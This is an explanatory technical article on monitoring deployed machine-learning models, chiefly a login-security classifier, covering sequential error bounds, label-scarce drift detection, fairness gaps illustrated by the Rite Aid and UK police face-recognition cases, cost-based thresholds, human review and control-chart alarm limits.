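Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, warn that methods based on confidence cannot guarantee anything because they rely on correlations that do not always hold. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a method for monitoring calibration continuously, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But checking calibration requires labels, because it means comparing predictions with outcomes. *ADAPT* retrains malware detectors on their own predictions, which can make a detector worse if engineers apply the technique carelessly.

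### Error bounds that hold however often one looks

Once the company has some labels, it has to decide whether a week with more errors reflects a real change or just chance. An ordinary confidence interval recalculated every day will eventually produce a false alarm, like the repeated tests described earlier. According to *When Your Model Stops Working*, ADWIN has a similar flaw because it limits false alarms within each window but not over the whole stream.

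Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas addressed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Labelled cases from before launch give an upper bound *U* on the model's normal average loss. After launch, each new label updates a lower bound *L*<sub>t</sub> on the average loss so far, and the operator gets an alarm when

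*L*<sub>t</sub> > *U* + *ε*

where *ε* is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is wide enough to hold at all times at once. If the average loss never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit that the operator sets in advance, however often anyone looks.

The method needs independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it makes no assumption about how the data change. It also works when labels arrive late, although the alarm is then delayed. The labelled cases must represent the traffic that the company cares about. A company that labels only suspended logins would be tracking precision, the share of suspensions that were correct, rather than the overall error rate.

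The company can build such a bound by betting, as with the conformal martingales described earlier. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the login model misses more than 20% of planted attacks. The stake doubles each time the model misses an attack and shrinks by a quarter each time it catches one. At a miss rate of 20% the bet is fair, so the chance that the stake will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. If the detection rate had fallen to 60%, the stake would typically pass 100 after about 44 planted attacks, or a day and a half.

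During a long healthy period, the stake shrinks to almost nothing and then takes a long time to recover. The average loss since launch is also slow to react. If the login model missed 10% of attacks for 300 days and then began to miss 40%, the average would take another 150 days to pass 20%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first that raises an alarm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a simpler one, resetting the stake to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. The guarantee is then weaker, because if the alarm is raised at a stake of *A*, it ensures only that a false alarm takes at least *A* cases on average.

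The typical number of labels needed to detect a real change is about ln *A* / *h*, where

*h* = *r* · ln(*r*/*τ*) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *τ*))

Here *τ* is the tolerated error rate and *r* is the new rate. The table compares the company's two sources of labels when the number of missed attackers rises from 10 to 40 a day, with *A* set so that false alarms occur at most about once a year.

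| Labels | *τ* | *r* | Labels needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 planted attacks a week | 20% | 40% | About 88 | 3 days |
| 1,000 random audits a day | 0.02% | 0.04% | About 166,000 | Over 5 months |

The guarantee against false alarms is equally strong for both. Random audits are slow because almost every login they label is harmless.

In experiments with image classifiers, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test separated harmful changes from harmless ones. On handwritten digits distorted in several ways, only shifting the image consistently raised an alarm, although a person would arguably find that the mildest distortion. On photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog did. These experiments supplied true labels throughout, so they show how well the statistics work but not where a security team would get the labels.

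### Doing without labels, or with very few

Amoukou and colleagues extended the method to cases without labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then track the share of cases where it predicts a large one. The second model can be rather inaccurate, as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones. The limit on false alarms holds only if good cases that the second model wrongly marks as bad do not become more common after launch.

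On artificial shifts in four datasets, the detector found 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, it found only 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. Security data are likely to be harder still. The second model learns from errors that people have already discovered, so a new attack that neither model distinguishes from normal activity would not change its estimate.

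Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct many artificial ones. In its basic form, their estimate is

error rate = *a* + (*b* − *c*)

where *a* is the error rate on unlabelled cases according to a second model's answers, *b* is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and *c* is the second model's figure for those same labelled cases. If the second model is too lenient, *b* exceeds *c* and the correction raises the estimate. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't depend on how good the second model is, though a poor one delays detection.

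In an image test with one true label for every 15 unlabelled cases, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a useful but modest gain over the method using only true labels, which raised one at about step 800. A label-free method raised no alarm. For the login model, the correction would be very noisy because it would depend on random audits that find one missed attack in ten days.

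Cao studied when to collect labels. If a company labels every 100th case, a change that comes just after a labelled case goes undetected for the next 99 cases. Cao proved that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of delay, but a rule that starts intensive labelling when the inputs change can. In tests on census data, the best of three label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful changes as the input-triggered rule, and the gap grew as labels became scarcer.

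The input-triggered rule fails when attacks change but the inputs don't. In Cao's hardest test of this kind, the rule missed the change in all 500 runs, while a combination with regular labelling missed it in 49. The rule also reacts to harmless changes. A model trained on Californians made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California, yet the rule triggered labelling for more than 99% of the cases there. If the login model's company used such a rule, opening an office in Lisbon could require staff to check nearly 100,000 logins a day, so the company would need to cap labelling after a change in inputs as well as before one.

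## How is bias monitored in a security model?

Once the company can measure the login model's overall error rates, it can also measure and compare them across groups of users. NIST's framework, whose wording on fairness is under revision, leaves the company to choose the groups and the size of an acceptable gap. The comparison is difficult because the usual measures of fairness conflict with one another, and a small group produces so few errors that a real gap can take weeks to show.

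### Which groups matter?

When a model assesses people, the obvious groups to compare are those defined by race, sex, age and disability, because unequal error rates between them can amount to unlawful discrimination. But a security model can also fail groups that no discrimination law covers. A mail filter trained mostly on English may quarantine legitimate messages in Finnish more often than those in English. A login model may flag logins from old phones as suspicious because attackers' software often imitates them, and lock out staff who haven't bought a new one. A model may also mistake system administrators for intruders, because both work at odd hours and connect to many machines.

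A vendor's overall error rate can also hide high error rates at its smaller customers. Suppose a mail filter serves a bank with 90,000 staff and 100 firms with 100 staff each, and everyone receives the same amount of mail. If the false positive rate is 0.1% at the bank and 1% at the small firms, the overall rate is 0.19%, which may look acceptable, but the average of the customers' individual rates is 0.99%.

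The company should choose which groups of users to compare before it sees the results, because anyone who divides the users in enough ways will find a gap by chance. The alarm thresholds also have to allow for these chance gaps.

### Three gaps that can't all be closed

A gap in the false positive rate means harmless users in one group are more likely to be locked out. A gap in the detection rate leaves one group's accounts less protected. A gap in precision means suspended users in one group are more likely to be innocent than those in another.

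Suppose the login model covers a head office and a sales office, each with 10,000 logins a day. Attackers target the sales office more, but the model has the same detection rate (90%) and false positive rate (0.1%) at both offices.

| | Head office | Sales office |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile logins | 10 | 50 |
| Attackers suspended | 9 | 45 |
| Innocent users suspended | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 47% | 82% |

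Lowering the sales office's precision to 47% would help no one. The model would have to suspend 50 innocent people there instead of 10 if its detection rate stayed the same, or let in 41 of the 50 attackers if its false positive rate stayed at 0.1%.

The conflict follows from the formula for precision, which can be rearranged as

precision / (1 − precision) = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) · (*d* / *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. If two groups have the same *d* and *f* but a different *b*, their precision has to differ. The only exceptions are a model that never suspends an innocent user and one that never catches an attacker.

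The company therefore has to decide which gap matters most. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of fraudulent applications for bank accounts, compares the groups' false positive rates, a criterion known as predictive equality. It uses this measure because the model's decisions punish people, but says the measure is far from sufficient. The same reasoning applies to the login model, which locks people out. For a malware detector that protects many customers, a gap in the detection rate is probably more serious, because a customer can't see what the detector missed.

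### How bias can grow while the average holds

Bank fraud data have most of the conditions that let bias grow unnoticed. *Turning the Tables* (2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which let researchers test a model's performance and fairness together on data that shift over time. It argues that most datasets used in fairness research lack such shifts and don't reflect how rare positive cases are in practice.

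*FairGBM* (2022) describes similar data from eight months of real applications to a large European bank. About one application in 100 was fraudulent, and that share changed gradually. Fraudsters adapted and honest customers' habits shifted, so a model trained on year-old data would do poorly on recent applications. Fraud was also clearly related to the applicant's reported age.

According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, banks usually cap the false positive rate at 5% to avoid driving customers away. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, of which 9,900 are honest, and its model wrongly flags 495 of the honest ones. One age group makes up a fifth of the honest applicants, and at launch the false positive rate is 5% for every group. Over the next year, that group's honest applications come to look more like fraud, and each month engineers adjust the decision threshold to keep the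 overall rate at 5%.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged in the age group (1,980 honest applicants) | 99 (5%) | 238 (12%) |
| Wrongly flagged among the rest (7,920) | 396 (5%) | 257 (3.2%) |
| Total | 495 (5%) | 495 (5%) |

The bank's main measure hasn't changed, and most applicants are better off than before. The adjustment that kept the average steady also hid the change in applicants' outcomes. A similar adjustment could have produced the login model's false positive rate for staff abroad, which is nine times everyone else's.

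The labels can also hide a gap. Suppose the login model wrongly suspends ten contractors and ten employees, and eight employees complain but only four contractors do. If the company counted only successful appeals, it would record half as many errors for contractors. Staff should therefore phone a random sample of people in each group who didn't challenge their suspensions.

A company can test whether its monitoring would detect any of this. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) added randomly generated columns to more than 500,000 real bank applications to introduce a known kind of bias. The researchers made ten versions of the dataset, trained models on the first six months of each and tested them on the last two. The login model's engineers could similarly add an invented group label to last year's logins, build in a growing gap,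 and count how many weeks pass before anyone sees it on the dashboard.

### Rite Aid

The US drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops. The system compared customers with images of people the company had marked as shoplifters or other wrongdoers, and alerted staff when it found a match. In December 2023 Rite Aid settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of failing to take reasonable measures to protect customers.

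According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, the complaint alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in shops where Black or Asian people were the largest group in the community than where white people were. Staff followed, confronted or expelled customers because of the alerts, and Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* mentions a search of an 11-year-old girl.

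The FTC listed several failures in Rite Aid's monitoring. The company did not prevent the use of low-quality images, which make false matches more likely. It did not regularly test the system's accuracy after deployment, and it had no procedure for tracking the rate of false matches or what staff did in response to them. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required these reports, which could have supplied labels from every shop, but did nothing to make sure that employees made them.

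Some of the errors could be detected without labels. According to the FTC's guidance to businesses on the case, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single image in five days, from over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. No shoplifter would visit that many shops in that time. A daily count of alerts per image would have ranked this image first, and someone could have deleted it on the first day.

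Under the settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition in this way for five years. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* adds that the company must set up a monitoring programme if it wants to use such systems for certain purposes later. It must also shut a system down if it can't control the risks to consumers, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Meeting that duty requires measurement, since a company that doesn't know its false match rate can hardly show that it controls the risk.

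Because Rite Aid settled, no court tested the allegations. The comparison between neighbourhoods also leaves some doubt about the cause. Shops in some areas may have had worse cameras or more images on their watchlists, and either could raise the number of false matches without any flaw in how the software handles particular faces. These problems would still harm customers, but they would need different remedies from a flaw in the software.

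### British police face searches: the tests

British police have figures by group, which Rite Aid never collected. Officers can compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify someone. The software returns photographs that score above a face-match threshold. An officer starts each search and reviews the results, so the software isn't an autonomous model, but the threshold determines whose faces the officer sees.

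The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a similar police inspectorate figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match.

The test reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own reference photograph in the database and 3,914 without it, where any match is false.

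| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, 3.8% for women overall and 9.9% for Black women. Checking race and sex separately would have missed this higher rate, so an operator should also check combinations of groups where there is enough data.

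At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappear, but detection rates diverge between groups. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. A strict threshold protects innocent people in every group, but the software then identifies suspects from some groups less often.

The size of the bias also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces false matches in every group and cuts the difference between the false match rates for Black women and white people from 60 percentage points to 10, but it increases the ratio between those rates from six to about 250. Ratios become huge and unreliable when the smaller rate is close to zero, so an operator should report the number of people affected alongside any ratio.

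A false match harms someone in the database who looks like the unknown person in the security camera image and usually belongs to the same group. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women, about 1% of those arrested, would make up 9% of the false matches. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. These shares are only illustrative because the real database isn't evenly balanced like the one in the test.

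The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect these results even more than the software does. A check on the algorithm alone would miss this effect. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives an example from a different use of face recognition, in which officers photograph someone with a phone. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales officers chose to scan, compared with 11% of people arrested and about 7% of the population.

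### Why police lowered the threshold again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500.

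In the council's documents, police forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence, and both a trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

Pete Fussey, a professor who has independently reviewed police face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also said that false matches waste police time. The APCC, which represents the police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, criticised the use of the system without adequate safeguards.

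Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost matches were correct, which would settle much of the argument. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same had been true in practice, most of the lost leads would have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed, and the laboratory warns that image quality affects scores. A correct match from a blurred image could easily fall below a strict threshold, so the police may have lost many good leads. They could have found out by following up a random sample of the matches that only the lower threshold returned.

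The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is in use. But according to the Home Office's summary, at the police's setting the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

The human checks were less dependable than the police's argument required. The police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). CaraComp notes that forces also did not always record their searches. Without those records, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none happened.

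Those responsible for oversight also learned of the bias late. Ministers first heard of it in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

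The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026, but now expects forces to be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027, according to *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police used version 5.5 of the existing software when 5.9 was the latest on sale, and the vendor told Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The government also plans to require independent bias tests by law and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

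### Small groups

A group that makes 5% of the company's logins has about five wrong suspensions a day. If its false positive rate doubles, it has about ten, but there can also be ten in a day by chance at the old rate. The table shows the range expected by chance 95% of the time.

| Days counted | Wrong suspensions at the usual rate | At double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 4 to 17 |
| 3 | 8 to 23 | 20 to 41 |
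| 7 | 24 to 47 | 54 to 87 |

The ranges still overlap slightly after three days and separate within a week. A group a tenth of that size, such as the 500 daily logins from a small branch, would need about ten weeks to reach the same certainty. The company can shorten the wait by combining similar branches, but the average may then hide a problem at one of them.

Gaps in the detection rate take even longer to find. The 5% group might face five attackers a day. The model normally misses one every two days, and the company may never hear about it. If testers planted 40 attacks a week that looked like logins from that group, they could measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 9 percentage points.

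When a test produces few errors, a difference between groups can be real without being statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory judged the differences in false matches at a threshold of 0.85 not statistically significant, but its rates imply only about eight false matches in all at that setting, about seven of them from searches for Black women. The test included 60 Black women. Adding more women would have helped more than adding photographs of the same women, because a person whom the software mistakes for somebody else in one photograph is likely to be mistaken for somebody else in another. For the same reason, the laboratory's margin of error for Black women at 0.80 is about twice what it would have been if every photograph had shown a different person.

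The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test makes a system more likely to pass. Two studies of the live face recognition that Essex Police use on crowds both found that it recognised Black men more reliably than anyone else. According to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), one study found the difference significant and the other did not. A range would be more informative than a pass or fail result. For example, after a week with 35 wrong suspensions, the company could report that the 5% group's false positive rate is between 0.07% and 0.14%.

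Counts from real use can be even smaller. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live system produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them incorrect, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that eight of ten people wrongly flagged were Black or from other ethnic minorities. Whether that indicates bias depends on who walked past the cameras. Chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 times if 40% of passers-by were from ethnic minorities, and about once in six if 60% were.

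### When nobody records the group

The company knows its users' countries, devices and job roles, but it probably has no record of their ethnicity or religion. EU and UK data protection law strictly limits the processing of such information. Staff may also have good reasons not to give it to the people who run a surveillance tool.

The company could use a proxy, a recorded trait that roughly stands in for the missing one. The FTC used neighbourhoods this way when it compared Rite Aid shops, so it didn't need to know any customer's race. But proxies usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.5% in one group and 0.1% in another. The company sorts users by postcode into two areas, and the first group makes up 70% of users in one area and 10% in the other. The areas' rates would then be 0.38% and 0.14%, so a fivefold gap would look less than threefold. A gap between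 proxy groups is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the actual groups have similar rates.

Testing volunteers is one way round the problem. The National Physical Laboratory's subjects stated their own ethnicity and consented to further tests, and a separate police office keeps the list that links their names to their test numbers. The login model's company could run a similar trial with a few hundred staff. The trial would still not measure bias for the smallest groups. The laboratory's test included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity but analysed only the three largest ethnic groups.

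Results can also expose individuals. If a monthly report shows one wrong suspension among the three blind employees at a branch, their colleagues can probably guess whose it was. The company can omit counts below a minimum, say ten people, from the reports it circulates and let one analyst see the full figures.

After auditing police forces, the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, told them to check that their face recognition is accurate and to reduce the risk of unfairness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition system over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

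### Does equalising errors weaken security?

Equalizing false positive rates across groups can let more attackers in. Suppose the company raises the decision threshold for staff abroad until their false positive rate matches everyone else's. Wrong suspensions in that group fall from 50 a day to about six. If 30 of the 100 daily attackers log in from abroad and the detection rate there drops from 90% to 60%, the model misses nine more of them each day. That brings the total missed to 19, just within the company's limit of 20. But attackers who discover the higher threshold will start to log in from abroad. Once 60 of the 100 do so, the model misses 28 a day.

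The company could also equalise the rates by suspending home staff as readily as staff abroad, but that would lock out another 400 innocent people a day.

Moving thresholds is the crudest remedy, and separate thresholds for different races or sexes may be illegal. Access to travel bookings could help the model distinguish a salesperson in Lisbon from a thief there, which might reduce both kinds of error. *FairGBM* builds limits on unfairness into training, so that training optimizes performance within those limits. Where a gap remains, a milder action, such as asking staff abroad for a second proof of identity, reduces the harm.

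Bias can also mean too little suspicion of one group, which the objection does not cover. The resulting low detection rate is a security weakness in its own right. At the strictest threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software missed 17% of the Black men it should have found and 1% of the Asian men. If the login model caught 90% of attacks on office staff but only 60% of those on contractors, attackers would soon learn to steal contractors' passwords. Closing that gap would make the whole company safer.

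## How are the thresholds chosen?

The company that runs the login model has to choose a decision threshold, above which the model suspends an account, and an alarm threshold for each measure the company monitors. The decision threshold depends on how much harm each of the two kinds of error does. An alarm threshold depends on how much harm the company will tolerate and how much the measure varies by chance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, confirms the lack of guidance on thresholds that came up in NIST's workshops and notes that practitioners still report false alerts from unsuitable thresholds.

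### What the errors cost

Suppose a wrong suspension costs the company $50 in lost working time and help-desk effort, and a missed attack costs $5,000 on average. If a login has probability *p* of being hostile, suspending the account costs (1 − *p*) · $50 on average, and allowing the login costs *p* · $5,000. Suspending is cheaper when

*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

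Here the threshold is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%, so the company should suspend an account even when the login is 98% likely to be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and shows that it can likewise be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Under this rule, the head of security described earlier, who would accept 500 extra lockouts a day to stop five more attackers, would break even. At these costs, the 500 lockouts total $25,000, and so do the five attacks.

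Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the company recorded a $5,000 loss for every missed attack and also a $5,000 gain for every attack it stopped, it would count the same loss twice, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

One threshold rarely suits every case. In Elkan's illustrative figures for card payments, refusing an honest customer costs $20, refusing a fraudster is worth $20, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2%. A bank with those costs should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Likewise, if the theft of an administrator's account would cost the company using the login model $50,000, the threshold for administrators should be 0.1%. The threshold also depends on the action. Asking for a second proof of identity might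 waste 50 cents of a user's time, and if it reliably stopped attackers, it would be worth doing whenever the probability of an attack exceeded 0.01%.

Operators' choices can differ widely, as published figures show. Stripe says it blocks payments that score 75 or more by default, and Microsoft reports 99% precision for attack disruption. A Stripe score of 75 does not necessarily mean a 75% probability of fraud. For Microsoft, a threshold at 99% probability would make sense only if a wrong action were 99 times as harmful as a missed attack, the reverse of the login model's ratio. Microsoft's actual threshold could be lower, because the 99% is an average over all the actions taken, and precision is lower for actions right at the threshold. A high threshold is still plausible for a feature that cuts off whole accounts and devices, especially if analysts can deal with the attacks it leaves alone.

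Banks often cap false positives on account applications at 5%. The same cap would let the login model suspend almost 5,000 innocent people a day. A customer who wants to know when a vendor considers its own model to be failing has to ask the vendor, because none of these figures is an alarm threshold.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Human review is a third option. Suppose a review costs $40 and the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than allowing the login when *p* · $5,000 exceeds $40, so when *p* is above 0.8%. It is cheaper than suspending the account when (1 − *p*) · $50 exceeds $40, so when *p* is below 20%.

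| Probability of attack | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of suspending | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 | $40 | $49.75 | Allow |
| 1% | $50 | $40 | $49.50 | Review |
| 10% | $500 | $40 | $45 | Review |
| 30% | $1,500 | $40 | $35 | Suspend |

Reviews save little, even though the band from 0.8% to 20% is wide. Compared with the better of the two automatic actions, a review saves at most about $9.50, and at 10% it saves $5. If a review cost only $10, the band would run from 0.2% to 80%, but at $49.50 or more it would vanish. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that such a limit exists for any pair of error costs.

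Because review saves so little, reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of a review. If the login model's reviewers are right 95% of the time, the review band shrinks to between 0.9% and 2.5%. At a probability of 10%, for example, their mistakes add about $27 to the $40 cost of a review, so suspending the account for $45 becomes the better choice. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, no band remains.

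Yu and colleagues tested several review rules on a model that predicts when the Columbia River gets too warm for salmon. They scored each rule by its daily loss, counting a review as 1 and a missed warm day as 100. A simple rule based on the model's own confidence had a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for a rule that combined six kinds of warning signal and 0.60 for a well-chosen automatic threshold with no reviewers. One hand-tuned rule sent 75% of days to reviewers and had a loss of 1.24, about twice the loss with no reviewers. Predicting river temperatures is very different from monitoring logins, but the result is a reason to start with the simple rule.

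This arithmetic leaves out waiting time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which derives a similar rule for documents, lists queueing delay and differences in reviewers' skill among the factors a practical version may need to include. If the login model holds a login until someone reviews it, an innocent user who waits an hour has in effect been suspended for an hour, so the $40 should include the cost of that hour.

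### When a score isn't a probability

All these thresholds require calibrated scores, which many models don't produce. Engineers often rebalance the training data because attacks are rare, and a model trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless logins will greatly overstate the risk in real traffic.

Elkan shows how to convert a rebalanced model's scores into real probabilities, if the hostile and harmless cases each look the same in training and in use. If one login in 1,000 is hostile, a score of 50% from the rebalanced model means a real probability of 0.1%. The review band of 0.8% to 20% then corresponds to scores from 89% to 99.6%. An engineer who applied the original percentages to the model's scores would suspend a large share of the staff.

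The same correction applies when attacks become more common. If attackers made 300 attempts a day instead of 100, a login that the model rated at 0.4% would have about a 1.2% chance of being an attack, enough to justify a review. The model would still rank logins as well as before, but its decision threshold would be too high.

### Tolerance and chance

An alarm threshold depends on the company's risk tolerance, which the executives set earlier at 150 wrong suspensions a day, and on the ordinary variation around the baseline of 100.

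If users get locked out independently of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of its average, here 10. A long-standing convention in factory quality control puts the limit three standard deviations above the average, as Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) explains:

limit = *λ* + 3√*λ*

With an average *λ* of 100, the limit is 130. Chance alone would push the count above 130, causing a false alarm, about once in 586 days, or 19 months. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about once in 741 days, or two years, because counts have a slightly longer upper tail than the bell curve.

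That figure is optimistic, partly because lockouts often come in clusters, for example when a phone update breaks an app that many staff use. If the company's records show a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, a limit of 130 would produce a false alarm about every six weeks. The company also doesn't learn of every wrong suspension the same day. If it counts only the 80 people who complain, the limit should be about 107 complaints.

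The two numbers are compatible here because the tolerance of 150 is well above any daily count that chance is likely to produce. A tolerance of 110 would be harder to monitor because even a healthy model would exceed it by chance about one day in seven. The company could still enforce that tolerance by counting over a week, since a healthy model's weekly total would exceed 770 by chance only about once in four and a half years.

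### Catching a small rise sooner

With a limit of 130, the alarm goes off on the first day if the false positive rate doubles. But if the true average rises from 100 to 110, the count exceeds 130 on only one day in 36. By the time the alarm goes off, the model has typically locked out about 360 extra innocent people.

Adding up the evidence over several days shortens the delay in detecting a rise. A weekly limit of 762 gives about one false alarm in two years and typically detects a rise to 110 after about 12 days. The CUSUM chart described earlier, which keeps a running sum of small deviations, does slightly better and doesn't have to wait for the week to end. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares CUSUM with the ordinary limit. The table shows the results as numbers of wrong suspensions.

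| True daily average | Days until an alarm, ordinary limit | Days until an alarm, running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 105 | 155 | 38 |
| 110 | 44 | 10 |
| 120 | 6 | 4 |
| 130 | 2 | 3 |

These figures assume the data follow a bell curve. They count alarms for falls as well as rises, so false alarms come about once in 370 days, compared with once in 741 days for rises alone. The running sum is better at detecting small changes and the ordinary limit is better at detecting large ones, so many operators of industrial processes use both.

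*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises against adding many informal rules, such as raising an alarm after seven days in a row above the average, because false alarms increase with each added rule. For the login model, the seven-day rule would catch a rise to 110 in about 17 days, but it would also add about one false alarm a year.

### Fifty measures at once

A company that monitors several groups, features and error types can easily have fifty measures. If each behaves like the count of wrong suspensions and has its own limit of 130, the company will get a false alarm about every 12 days (every 15 on the bell-curve approximation). Engineers who investigate two or three of these a month and find nothing may well stop looking. Singh calls this alarm fatigue and notes that it can lead engineers to ignore or disable monitoring signals.

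The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of measures. For fifty measures, it raises each limit from 130 to about 142.

| True daily average on one measure | Days until an alarm, limit 130 | Days until an alarm, limit 142 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 36 | 690 |
| 130 | 2 | 7 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |

The correction doesn't make a doubling of the error rate harder to detect, but it makes a rise to 110 almost impossible to notice. Singh's simulations of drift monitoring showed the same trade-off, with far fewer false alarms but often lower sensitivity.

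The correction weakens running sums much less. If the company raised the running sum's limit from 5 to 8.5 standard deviations, it would get roughly one false alarm every year and a half across all fifty measures, by a standard approximation. It would still detect a rise to 110 on any one measure in about 17 days. Companies with many measures therefore have more reason than others to accumulate evidence over time.

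The measures also don't all need the same treatment. The company could keep the limit of 130 for the five most important ones, which would produce about one false alarm every four months, and check the rest with much stricter limits or only in a monthly report.

### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

A population stability index above 0.1 usually prompts an investigation, and one above 0.25 may prompt a new model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both cut-offs to an example in a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. Neither cut-off is tied to a particular size of change or to the variation that chance produces.

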